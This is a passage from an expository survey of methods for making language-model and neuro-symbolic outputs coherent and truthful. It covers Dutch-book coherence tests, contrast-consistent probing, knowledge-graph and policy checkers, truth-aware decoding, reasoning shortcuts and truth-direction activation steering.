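Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the relations among a set of events at once. They treat the stated probabilities as prices for bets and compute the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. In the example with 0.7 and 0.5, the bettor could sell bets on A and on "not A", each paying 1 if it wins. The bettor receives 1.2 and pays out 1, making a profit of 0.2 on a total stake of 2, or 0.1 per unit staked. They prove that this profit per unit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast,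 where distance is the largest change to any single probability. The profit is zero exactly when the forecast is coherent, which is de Finetti's theorem about bets.

Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about a stock's next-day return for 100 combinations of stock and date. Each combination had 14 questions, such as whether the return would fall within a given range, and the models answered each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

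Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the incoherence. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, made the forecasts less coherent. Some remarks increased incoherence about tenfold.

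These results show that the wording of a question can produce contradictions that the model avoids when it forecasts the events together. The coherent forecasts may still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses projection only for measurement. It projects a model's probabilities onto a coherent set and records how far they move. It defines coherence using a theory of probability in which a statement can be true, false, or neither.

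### Consistent falsehoods

Suppose a model answers that a swallow is a fish and that a swallow has gills. Both answers are false, but they satisfy the rule "fish have gills", so a solver with only that rule would not change them. Using probabilities doesn't fix this, because a model can give "fish" 0.9 and "gills" 0.95, which is coherent even though both should be near zero.

More rules can expose this error. If the model also answers that a swallow is a bird, the rule "no bird is a fish" creates a conflict, and the solver may flip "a swallow is a fish" to false. But if the model denies that a swallow is a bird, its answers satisfy the rule and the error remains.

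Adding more general rules cannot remove the problem entirely. BeliefBank's rules apply to any X, so they treat all animals alike. A system could answer every question about swallows as if it were about trout, and vice versa. If the correct answers obey all the rules, so do these swapped answers, because each animal still has a complete and consistent set of properties. Telling the two sets of answers apart requires at least one fact specific to swallows or trout. Kassner and colleagues found that such facts help. When a person corrected the wrong answers, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions, BeliefBank's final F1 score and consistency each rose by two points beyond the effect of the corrected answers themselves.

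### Searching inside a network for truth

Some researchers have used consistency to look for truth inside a network instead of correcting its answers. A language model may output a statement that it internally encodes as false, for example because it is imitating a text full of errors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches for these encodings without being told which answers are correct.

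CCS works as follows:

1. It turns each question into two texts, one that ends with "yes" and one that ends with "no".
2. It runs the model on both and records the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. It subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the difference between the two words is not an obvious signal.
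3. It trains a probe, a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a number between 0 and 1.

If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "no" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the CCS loss requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues reported that, across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

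Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that other features satisfy these conditions just as well as truth. For example, a probe could return p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if a question contains the word "banana", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The two values always sum to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible, even though the probe only detects the word "banana". The same construction works for any yes/no property of a question.

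They also proved that one can reverse a probe's answers on any selection of questions without changing the loss, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses an answer but changes neither term of the loss. Reversing every answer turns a probe for truth into a probe for falsehood, so even with a successful CCS probe, one needs outside information to tell which answers mean "true".

The proof allows the probe to be any function, but CCS uses a weighted sum of activations, so it can learn the banana feature only if the activations encode the combination of the word and the final "yes" or "no". Farquhar and colleagues tested whether real networks encode this combination. They added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and CCS often learned to predict which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, a fictional character called Alice gave an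 opinion about each review, and the probe often predicted that opinion. Simple clustering methods failed in similar ways, while probes trained on correct answers did much better. The experiments suggest that CCS finds whichever suitable feature is most prominent, which in ordinary prompts may happen to be the correct answer.

One possible reply is to add more rules. The banana probe satisfies the rule for negation, but it would probably break rules that link different questions, such as "if A and B are both true, then A is true". Burns argued in 2022 that a model is likely to have only a few features that behave like truth across many such tests, few enough for researchers to examine individually. This reply answers the objection about bananas better than the one about Alice, because a character with a false but consistent view of the world satisfies the same logical rules as an honest expert.

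Another response is to make distracting features less prominent. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, group similar activations and subtract each group's average before training the probe. If one group contains the prompts with "banana" and another those with "shed", the subtraction removes much of the difference between the groups. They report that probes then find the intended feature more often despite such distractions, but acknowledge that the method does not separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

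## Using stored facts as the constraint

General rules cannot distinguish correct answers about swallows and trout from answers with the two animals swapped, but a stored fact about swallows can. In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy treat each fact as a special kind of constraint. On this view, a database also defines a feasible set, which contains every text whose claims agree with it.

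A common format for stored facts is the knowledge graph, a database of triples that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. One triple in the knowledge graph Freebase is (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile). Although comparing two triples is easy, testing whether a model's output belongs to the constraint set is hard because a program first has to turn its sentences into triples.

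### From a sentence to a verdict

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, asked a language model where Russell, a former American football player, is from. It correctly answered Mobile, Alabama, but wrote in its reasoning that he was born in Tampa. Suppose a model writes, "Russell, who was born in Tampa, played for Oakland." Checking this sentence against Freebase takes five steps, and each can fail.

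1. The program finds the claims. This sentence makes two, and the false one is in a subordinate clause. If the program misses it, the error goes unchecked.
2. It identifies the entities. Many people are called Russell, and a correct lookup for the wrong one gives a meaningless verdict.
3. It translates the claim into (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Tampa). This is easy for "born in" but not for "from", since people can be from a city where they were not born.
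4. It looks up the triple and finds Mobile instead of Tampa. This is a contradiction only because a person has just one birthplace. If the relation were "child", a different stored name would prove nothing. "Born in Alabama" would not match either, unless the program also knew that Mobile is in Alabama.
5. It permits the claim, repairs it or refuses to output it.

A repair is a kind of projection in which distance is the number of entries that change. Replacing Tampa with Mobile changes one entry, but so does replacing Russell with anyone born in Tampa, so many repairs are tied. Mousavi and Termehchy describe the same difficulty in databases, where an inconsistency usually has many possible repairs and researchers often prefer those that change the least. That preference can't choose between the tied repairs here, so the program has to assume that the sentence is about Russell.

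### How small error rates add up

If a checker judges 99% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all 50 claims in a text correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each claim instead depends on all five steps, and each step is 99% accurate, the chance is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. To judge every claim correctly in 99% of 50-claim texts, the checker could misjudge only about one claim in 5,000.

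In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same texts. A checker that picks the wrong Russell, for example, will probably misjudge every claim about him. If errors aren't independent, a checker that is right on 99% of claims could get anywhere from 50% of the texts completely right, if no text contains two errors, to 99%, if an error always affects all 50 claims in a text.

### Truth-Aware Decoding

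A program can also apply the check while the model is writing, by masking tokens that would make the text false. *Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) proposes a method in which an oracle labels every possible next token as safe or unsafe given the text so far. The program picks the most probable safe token, or stops if there are none. In a second version, the program retrieves more documents when the safe tokens have little total probability, and abstains if that doesn't help.

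Their main theorem guarantees that the output always agrees with the knowledge base. Let K be the set of texts that agree with it. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- the empty text is in K;
- the oracle is sound, which means that if a text is in K and the oracle approves a next token, the text with that token added is also in K.

The proof starts with the empty text and adds one approved token at a time. By the second assumption, which is the whole inductive step, each addition keeps the text in K, so the final text is in K. The proof uses nothing about language, facts or the model. In Alpay and Alakkad's version for the proof assistant Lean, the model has no probabilities, and the program takes the first approved token from a fixed list. Their example has three tokens, "fact", "support" and "filler". The oracle rejects only "filler", and the program outputs "fact fact fact".

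Given the theorem, the whole difficulty therefore lies in building a sound oracle. It has to carry out the five steps above on unfinished sentences, where the right verdict may depend on what comes next. For example, "The claim that Russell was born in Tampa" can continue with "is false", so an oracle that rejects "Tampa" there also blocks a true sentence. Alpay and Alakkad prove that whenever the oracle rejects a truthful continuation, there is some truthful text the method cannot produce. They also acknowledge that if the oracle misses some contradictions, a text can pass every check and still contradict the knowledge base.

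A second theorem assumes that the oracle also approves every truthful continuation. Under that assumption, the output is at least as probable as any other truthful text through the first token where they differ. The complete output can still be less probable, as in the earlier example with starting tokens A and B, where the more probable first token leads to the less probable valid text.

Alpay and Alakkad present a "numerical example" that emulates existing benchmarks, in which accuracy rises from 72% to 89% on 1,000 prompts. These figures are not measurements, and the paper names neither a model nor a set of prompts. They also calculate the method's speed from an assumed 4.52 processor cycles per token, which gives 553 million tokens per second, far beyond any real language model. The paper therefore offers no evidence of how often the method would prevent a false statement.

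### Restricting a model to paths in a knowledge graph

Luo and colleagues tested their method, which constrains the model's reasoning but not the final answer. Their program identifies the entities in a question, lists every path of up to two triples that starts from one of them, and restricts the model's reasoning to those paths. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained for this task writes ten such paths, each with a suggested answer. A general model such as ChatGPT then reads these and writes the final answer.

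They define "zero hallucination" to mean that every path the model writes exists in the graph. The masking guarantees this, but not that the path is relevant, that the triples are true, or that the final answer follows from them.

They tested the method on two sets of questions, using a part of Freebase with 2.6 million entities and 8.3 million triples. The table shows how often the predictions included at least one correct answer:

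| Method | WebQSP (1,628 questions) | CWQ (3,531 harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning with ChatGPT | 92.6% | 72.7% |

So about 7% of the questions in the first set and 27% in the second got no correct answer, even though the model had invented no paths. Luo and colleagues also report that 100% of the reasoning was faithful to the graph, but they calculated this only for questions the system answered correctly.

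The constraint probably explains little of the improvement on the harder questions. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the share of correct answers on CWQ hardly changed, although only 48.1% of the correct answers then came with a path that exists in the graph. On WebQSP, removing it reduced accuracy. In another test on WebQSP, they kept the constraint but used Llama-3.1-8B without the special training. The model gave a correct answer to only 28% of questions, less than half of what ChatGPT achieved alone. The model needs training to choose a relevant path from the many that exist.

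Even a path that leads to the right answer may not prove it. When asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system found that Ferguson has a child, Thomas, and that Thomas has a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, but the path shows only that they have a child together.

The method also works with graphs that the path-writing model wasn't trained on, though less well in specialised fields. With a medical knowledge graph, it raised ChatGPT's score from 64 to 66 on 100 multiple-choice questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

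### Checking answers against written rules

Many useful records are written documents, such as a company's refund policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker for them called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a chatbot's responses follow the customer's rules in its general release announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

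An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the system works. A language model first translates the document into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the conversation into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system continues only if all three translations agree. A solver then compares the conclusion with the rules:

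- if the rules and premises imply the conclusion, the answer is "valid";
- if they imply that the conclusion is false, it is "invalid";
- if they imply neither, it is "satisfiable";
- if the premises themselves contradict the rules, it is "impossible".

In the paper's example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough, and it says no.

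Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is too much. With credits, the price rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. The total is then (23.125 + 9) × 1.1 ≈ $35.34, which is low enough. The solver finds both cases and returns "satisfiable" because the chatbot's answer holds only if the visitor doesn't use credits. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the answer.

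"Valid" therefore means that the answer follows from the translated rules and from the premises in the conversation. The solver doesn't check whether the visitor really is a senior. AWS warns customers that the checks validate exactly the text they receive, even if someone has manipulated it.

### What the 99% means

An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report "soundness" above 99%. Unlike the soundness of an oracle in Truth-Aware Decoding, this is a rate, which they define as

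1 − (number of wrong approvals)/(number of all decisions).

A checker that rejects every answer scores 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of correct answers that the system approves. They chose the measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval.

The test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 377 were correct. The researchers created most of the incorrect answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition or reversing the claim. They tested each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them on correct answers. They compared the system with language models that judge the answers directly, and with two earlier systems, LINC and Logic-LM, that also translate text into logic for a solver.

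| Method | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | Failures to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 5 |
| The same, with one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 1 |
| Language-model judge, three votes | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | n/a |
| Language-model judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | n/a |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 696 |
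| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 13.6% | 1,149 |

The system wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers in total, so about 5.6% of the approved answers a customer might see were wrong. It also approved only 15% of the correct answers. The judge with extended thinking approved almost four times as many correct answers, and its approvals were wrong only slightly more often. So the solver's advantage in this test came mostly from approving fewer answers. Its small number of translation failures is a clearer advance, since LINC failed to translate 41% of the items and Logic-LM 68%.

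An and colleagues argue that a low approval rate is acceptable because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. AWS recommends asking the user for clarification when the verdict is "satisfiable" or the translations disagree, and rewriting the answer otherwise. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same checker judged the rewritten answers, so this increase doesn't show how many were correct.

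Each rewrite also gives the checker another chance to approve a wrong answer. The test set contained 14 questions that the documents do not answer. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one of them. The judge with three votes approved answers to nine, and three other checkers approved answers to all 14.

### Errors in the translated rules

If the translation of the document is wrong, the solver enforces the wrong rules. An and colleagues found an example in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The translation turned both passages into strict rules, which contradict each other for these passengers, so the checker marked a correct answer as "impossible".

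Correcting this policy took several hours. In a test with 62 items, the correction raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. The absence of wrong approvals is weak evidence of perfect reliability, because only 18 items were faulty and the researchers had used about two thirds of the test while making corrections. Even a checker that approves 15% of faulty answers has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 18.

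Some passages have no single correct translation. The policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether this applies to passengers who travelled anyway, so someone at the airline has to decide. In June 2026, AWS added tools that help customers refine their rules. AWS notes in its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

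### How often translations go wrong

Errors in Amazon's test could come from translating the document or the conversation. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the translation step in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*. They gave language models 300 problems in plain English, such as scheduling jobs with deadlines of different importance. The models wrote code that encoded each problem as weighted MaxSAT, the format that BeliefBank uses, and an exact solver then solved it. A wrong result therefore comes from the model's code, not the solver.

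The table shows how often the result satisfied all the requirements and was the best possible. In the last two columns, the models planned the translation before writing it.

| Type of problem | GPT-5.5, answering directly | Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering directly | GPT-5.5, with solver | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unconnected points in a network | 0% | 0% | 51% | 56% |
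| Scheduling | 0% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Covering a list of items with few sets | 29% | 34% | 82% | 87% |

Translation worked far better than answering directly, but it still failed on 13% to 49% of the problems. Most failures involved preferences. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 92% of scheduling problems without preferences, but on only 20% with two of the three kinds of preference.

Higher translation accuracy often comes from testing on easier sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into a logic for statements about the order of events. It reaches 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two filtered test sets, after its developers removed 48.43% of the original benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. For traffic law, the main obstacle was that the formal vocabulary lacked terms for what the law describes.

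Checking a translation is also difficult. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Agreement suggests that the translation is good but doesn't prove it. If the first step turns "may" into "must", the English version will contain "must", and the second formal version will repeat the mistake.

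*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead compares a translation with the readings that a fixed set of grammatical rules allows for the sentence. When this check was used to filter translations, the system correctly answered every problem it didn't decline. Repairing a bad translation was harder. Language models succeeded 4.8% of the time without feedback and 22.8% with it. Showing them the closest permitted reading, which is roughly what a projection would return, raised the rate to 62.6%.

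### What the record lacks

Luo and colleagues' system answered "Ken Barlow" when asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*. The right answer is William Roache, but the graph didn't contain that fact, and a constraint on paths can't produce a missing fact.

A checker needs a rule for claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts. Suppose a text makes 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and an error-free record confirms 80% of the true claims and contradicts 80% of the false ones. If the checker permits only claims that the record confirms, it lets through 72 true claims and no false ones, but blocks the other 18 true claims. If it blocks only claims that the record contradicts, it lets through all 90 true claims and 2 false ones.

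The strict rule makes sense when the record is complete by definition. A refund policy nearly meets this condition, because passengers are entitled to a refund under the policy only if it grants one. But Freebase describes people and places that exist independently of it, so a missing triple is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

### Outdated and incorrect entries

Another of Luo and colleagues' test questions is which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents. The system followed an irrelevant path and answered "Queensland", the state she governed. The test set gives South Brisbane as the correct answer, which also matches the record, but that answer is out of date because Bligh left parliament in 2012.

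One remedy is to store dates with each fact, for example that Bligh represented South Brisbane from 1995 to 2012. The translation step then has to determine which date a sentence refers to, because "Bligh represents South Brisbane" is false today but true in a news article from 2010. An and colleagues list unstated time references and ambiguous pronouns among the things their system can mistranslate. Other claims depend on the situation. For example, price lists don't contain the day of a visit, which determines whether a visitor to the park pays the low-season price.

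A record can also be wrong from the start. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a path through an incorrect triple still counts as free of hallucination under their definition. They suggest comparing several sources, which helps only if the sources don't share the error.

As with a slightly false physical law, whether to enforce an imperfect record depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose the record is correct on 95% of claims, its errors are independent of the model's, and the program replaces every claim that disagrees with the record. The output is then as accurate as the record, however accurate the model was. If the model is right 80% of the time, then out of 100 claims the program corrects 19 and makes 4 correct ones wrong. If the model is right 99% of the time, the program corrects about 1 and makes about 5 wrong.

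## Constraints whose terms are learned by a network

A person can check a stored record for mistakes, but many constraints mention things that no record lists, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. A program can't apply the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" directly to a camera image, so a network first has to detect what the image contains. An enforcement layer can then guarantee that the car's decision follows the rule given the network's output, but it can't guarantee that the output is correct.

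Labelling every object in every training image is expensive, so developers often train such systems on the final answers alone. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual structure in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A network turns the input into concepts, such as "pedestrian", and a layer of fixed rules derives the answer from them. Training adjusts the network until the answers are right.

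The answers can be right even if the concepts don't mean what their names suggest. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut. For example, a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light makes the car stop exactly when it should.

### Reading both bits backwards

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network looks at an image of two handwritten bits and reports what they are, and a fixed rule computes the exclusive-or of the reported bits. Training checks only the final answer. Here is what happens if the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

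| Bits in the image | Bits reported | Answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets every answer right even though it reports every bit incorrectly. Each answer also equals the exclusive-or of the reported bits, so the outputs always satisfy the rule, and a layer such as CASPER would change nothing. More training images wouldn't help either, because the network already has the lowest possible loss on all four combinations.

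Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for counting such solutions. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A way of reading the inputs fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

If the network reads both bits together, it can report either of two pairs for each of the four images without changing the answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which one is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If it reads each bit separately and in the same way, it can only read bits correctly, flip them, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two make every answer 0, so flipping is the only shortcut.

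The number of shortcuts grows very quickly when many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. With three yes-or-no concepts for driving (green light, red light and pedestrian), one of the eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". Suppose all eight occur in the training data and the network reads the whole image at once. For each of the seven "stop" combinations, the network can output any of the seven and still give the right answer. That allows 7⁷ mappings, of which one is correct and the other 823,542 are shortcuts.

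A network that reads the two bits separately has no shortcut if the answer is their sum instead of their exclusive-or, because flipping the bits turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which gives 2 instead of 0. Marconato and colleagues review a theorem that generalises this example. It assumes that one network reads each of k objects separately, and that the answer for k copies of one value always differs from the answer for k copies of another. The error rate on concepts is then at most on the order of the kth root of the error rate on answers. For example, if there are two objects and one answer in 10,000 is wrong, at most one object in 100 is misread, up to a constant factor.

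Whether a network learns to read digits correctly also depends on the training data. If the data contain only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Training on a full set of sums rules this out.

### When misread concepts cause harm

Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts do no harm if users need only accurate answers that obey the rules, and the inputs and rules stay the same. Shortcuts become a problem when someone uses the concepts for something else.

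Suppose engineers install the driving network in an ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the rule lets the ambulance drive on in an emergency when there are people in the road. The rule is sensible, and the ambulance obeys it according to the network's classifications.

The same mistake affects explanations and formal checks. If someone asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system cites a red light that isn't there. Engineers can prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but the proof covers people in the road only if the concept activates for them.

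As in the daffodil example, a network can also satisfy a rule by never predicting the condition that triggers it. A network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, stop" on every image. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), this is a particular problem when few examples have labels and the rules supply most of the training signal.

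### How common shortcuts are, and what removes them

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems. Marconato and colleagues say the frequency is hard to gauge, but they cite nine studies in which networks trained in standard ways learned shortcuts. These studies show that shortcuts arise naturally on benchmarks, but they don't measure what fraction of trained networks have them. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues also found shortcuts when the training set was large and unbiased.

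That paper traces shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the structure of the network. Each suggests a remedy, and the exclusive-or example shows how much the remedies differ. One can require that the original image be recoverable from the reported bits, so that different pairs of bits never get the same report. One can train the network on a second task, such as saying whether both bits are 1. Or one can label the bits in one of the four kinds of image. Applying the counting formula to each remedy gives these numbers of shortcuts:

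| Remedy | Bits read together | Bits read separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1 |
| Image must be recoverable | 3 | 1 |
| Second task | 3 | 0 |
| One kind of image labelled | 7 | 0 |

Reading the bits separately helps most here, but it requires inputs that split into separate objects, and a street scene doesn't split neatly. Recovering the image can't rule out the flip, because flipped bits contain the same information as correct ones. Enough labels always help. When the network reads the bits together, each newly labelled kind of image halves the number of possible readings, so labelling all four leaves only the correct one. But training on answers alone was meant to avoid the cost of labels. No remedy worked widely in the 2023 experiments, and Marconato and colleagues still list effective remedies without heavy labelling as an open problem.

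Checking a set of rules for shortcuts in advance is also hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. A simpler test looks for two values that can be swapped without changing any answer, such as 0 and 1 in the exclusive-or task. Any task with such a pair has a shortcut, but a task may have shortcuts even without one. If a task has shortcuts, Takemura and colleagues' program adds constraints until only the intended reading remains, which takes at most one round per alternative reading.

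Another approach accepts that shortcuts may remain and tries to make the network uncertain about the affected concepts. Suppose a system gives equal weight to the correct reading and the flipped one, so that for an image of 0 and 1 it assigns probability 0.5 to each of "0, 1" and "1, 0". The answer is 1 either way, so the system is certain of the answer but completely uncertain about each bit, and users can see that they shouldn't rely on the bits. This works only if the network can represent the two bits jointly. If it treats them as independent, giving each a probability of 0.5 makes the answer uncertain as well.

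### Learning the rules as well

In all of these examples, a person wrote the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns the rules together with the concepts. In one task, it receives only pictures of Sudoku puzzles and their solutions, and must learn both to recognize the digits and to infer the rules. It expresses each rule as a limit on how many statements in a particular set can be true.

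Learning the symbols requires correct rules, and learning the rules requires correct symbols. Li and colleagues note that several assignments of symbols often satisfy the same learned rules. The rules can also become trivial. Suppose the intended rule is z ≥ 1, where z is 0 or 1, so z must be 1 (true). The system may instead learn z ≥ 0, which always holds, so a solver enforcing it would exclude nothing. To counter this, the training objective favours tight limits and keeps each rule close to its own starting point, so that the rules don't all become the same.

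### Moving hidden states towards "true"

One can also apply a learned constraint inside a language model. At each layer, the model represents each token as a hidden state, which is a long list of activations. Contrast-consistent search looks for a representation of truth in these states without using labels, but many other methods start from labelled examples.

The simplest method takes the average hidden state for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. The difference, d, is a "truth direction". Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe how to use such a direction while the model is running. The program replaces a hidden state x with

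x + α·d,

where α sets the strength of the change. This is called activation steering.

For example, suppose hidden states had only two entries, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then d = (2, 0). With α = 1, steering moves the state (0.5, 2) to (2.5, 2). It also moves (3, 0), which was already on the "true" side, to (5, 0). Ordinary steering is therefore not a projection, which would leave (3, 0) unchanged.

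A projection would move only the states on the wrong side of a threshold. The halfway point between the two averages has d·x = 4, so one could require d·x ≥ 4. This is a single linear inequality, and the nearest valid state is

x + d · ReLU(4 − d·x)/‖d‖².

The state (0.5, 2) then moves to (2, 2), and (3, 0) stays where it is. Some steering methods use a threshold in this way, though they may push the state past it. The threshold also has to suit ordinary text. If the hidden states of a harmless request fall below it, the program will change them too, which can make the model's answers worse.

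The constraint d·x ≥ 4 is now hard, but it only restricts a weighted sum of activations at one layer, so later layers can still produce a false sentence from a hidden state that satisfies it.

What the direction captures depends on the examples. If they contrast honest answers with answers from a model told to lie, the direction may capture honesty, meaning that the output matches what the model internally represents as true, which can still be false.

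Averages can also miss a difference between true and false statements. If some entry is always 0 for true statements, and −2 or 2 equally often for false ones, the two groups are easy to tell apart but have the same average. Pham and colleagues therefore map hidden states into a larger space using random weights and a nonlinear function, steer them there, and map them back. They report better steering, including on truthfulness tests.

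### Why a truth direction might exist

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A model that detects a falsehood can then better predict the rest of the text. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear after the claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

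They checked this with news articles in which annotators had marked whether each reported event happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If falsehoods were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

A very small language model was trained on sequences with two subjects and two attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the others both were random. The model first memorised the correct pairs. Later, a weighted sum of the values in its hidden states could separate true sequences from false ones.

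The model compares the attribute it has memorised with the one in its input. If they match, as they do in a true sequence, parts of the hidden state cancel and its geometric length shrinks. The next step rescales every hidden state to the same length, which enlarges the remaining entries for true sequences. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their simplest model, no weighted sum of the entries separates true from false at the attribute without this rescaling.

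In this model, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with the subject in the training data. The paper similarly describes the truth encoding in real language models as consistency with the majority of training examples. If most of a model's training texts repeat a mistake, a direction of this kind would presumably mark the mistake as true. Moving hidden states along that direction would then make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

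### New topics, negation and invented cities

Researchers disagree about how well truth directions transfer. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, earlier work found a single direction that separates true from false statements on subjects as different as arithmetic and capital cities. They add that this direction can shift when statements contain "not", and that it may reflect features of a particular dataset.

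Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They tested 16 open models on about 22,700 statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Roughly half contained a negation. Common methods did not yield a direction that was both reliable and transferable between settings, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. Both accounts can be right if the direction works for frequent, simple facts, the case Ravfogel and colleagues call robust. But a constraint should hold for every output, so the failures matter more here than the successes.

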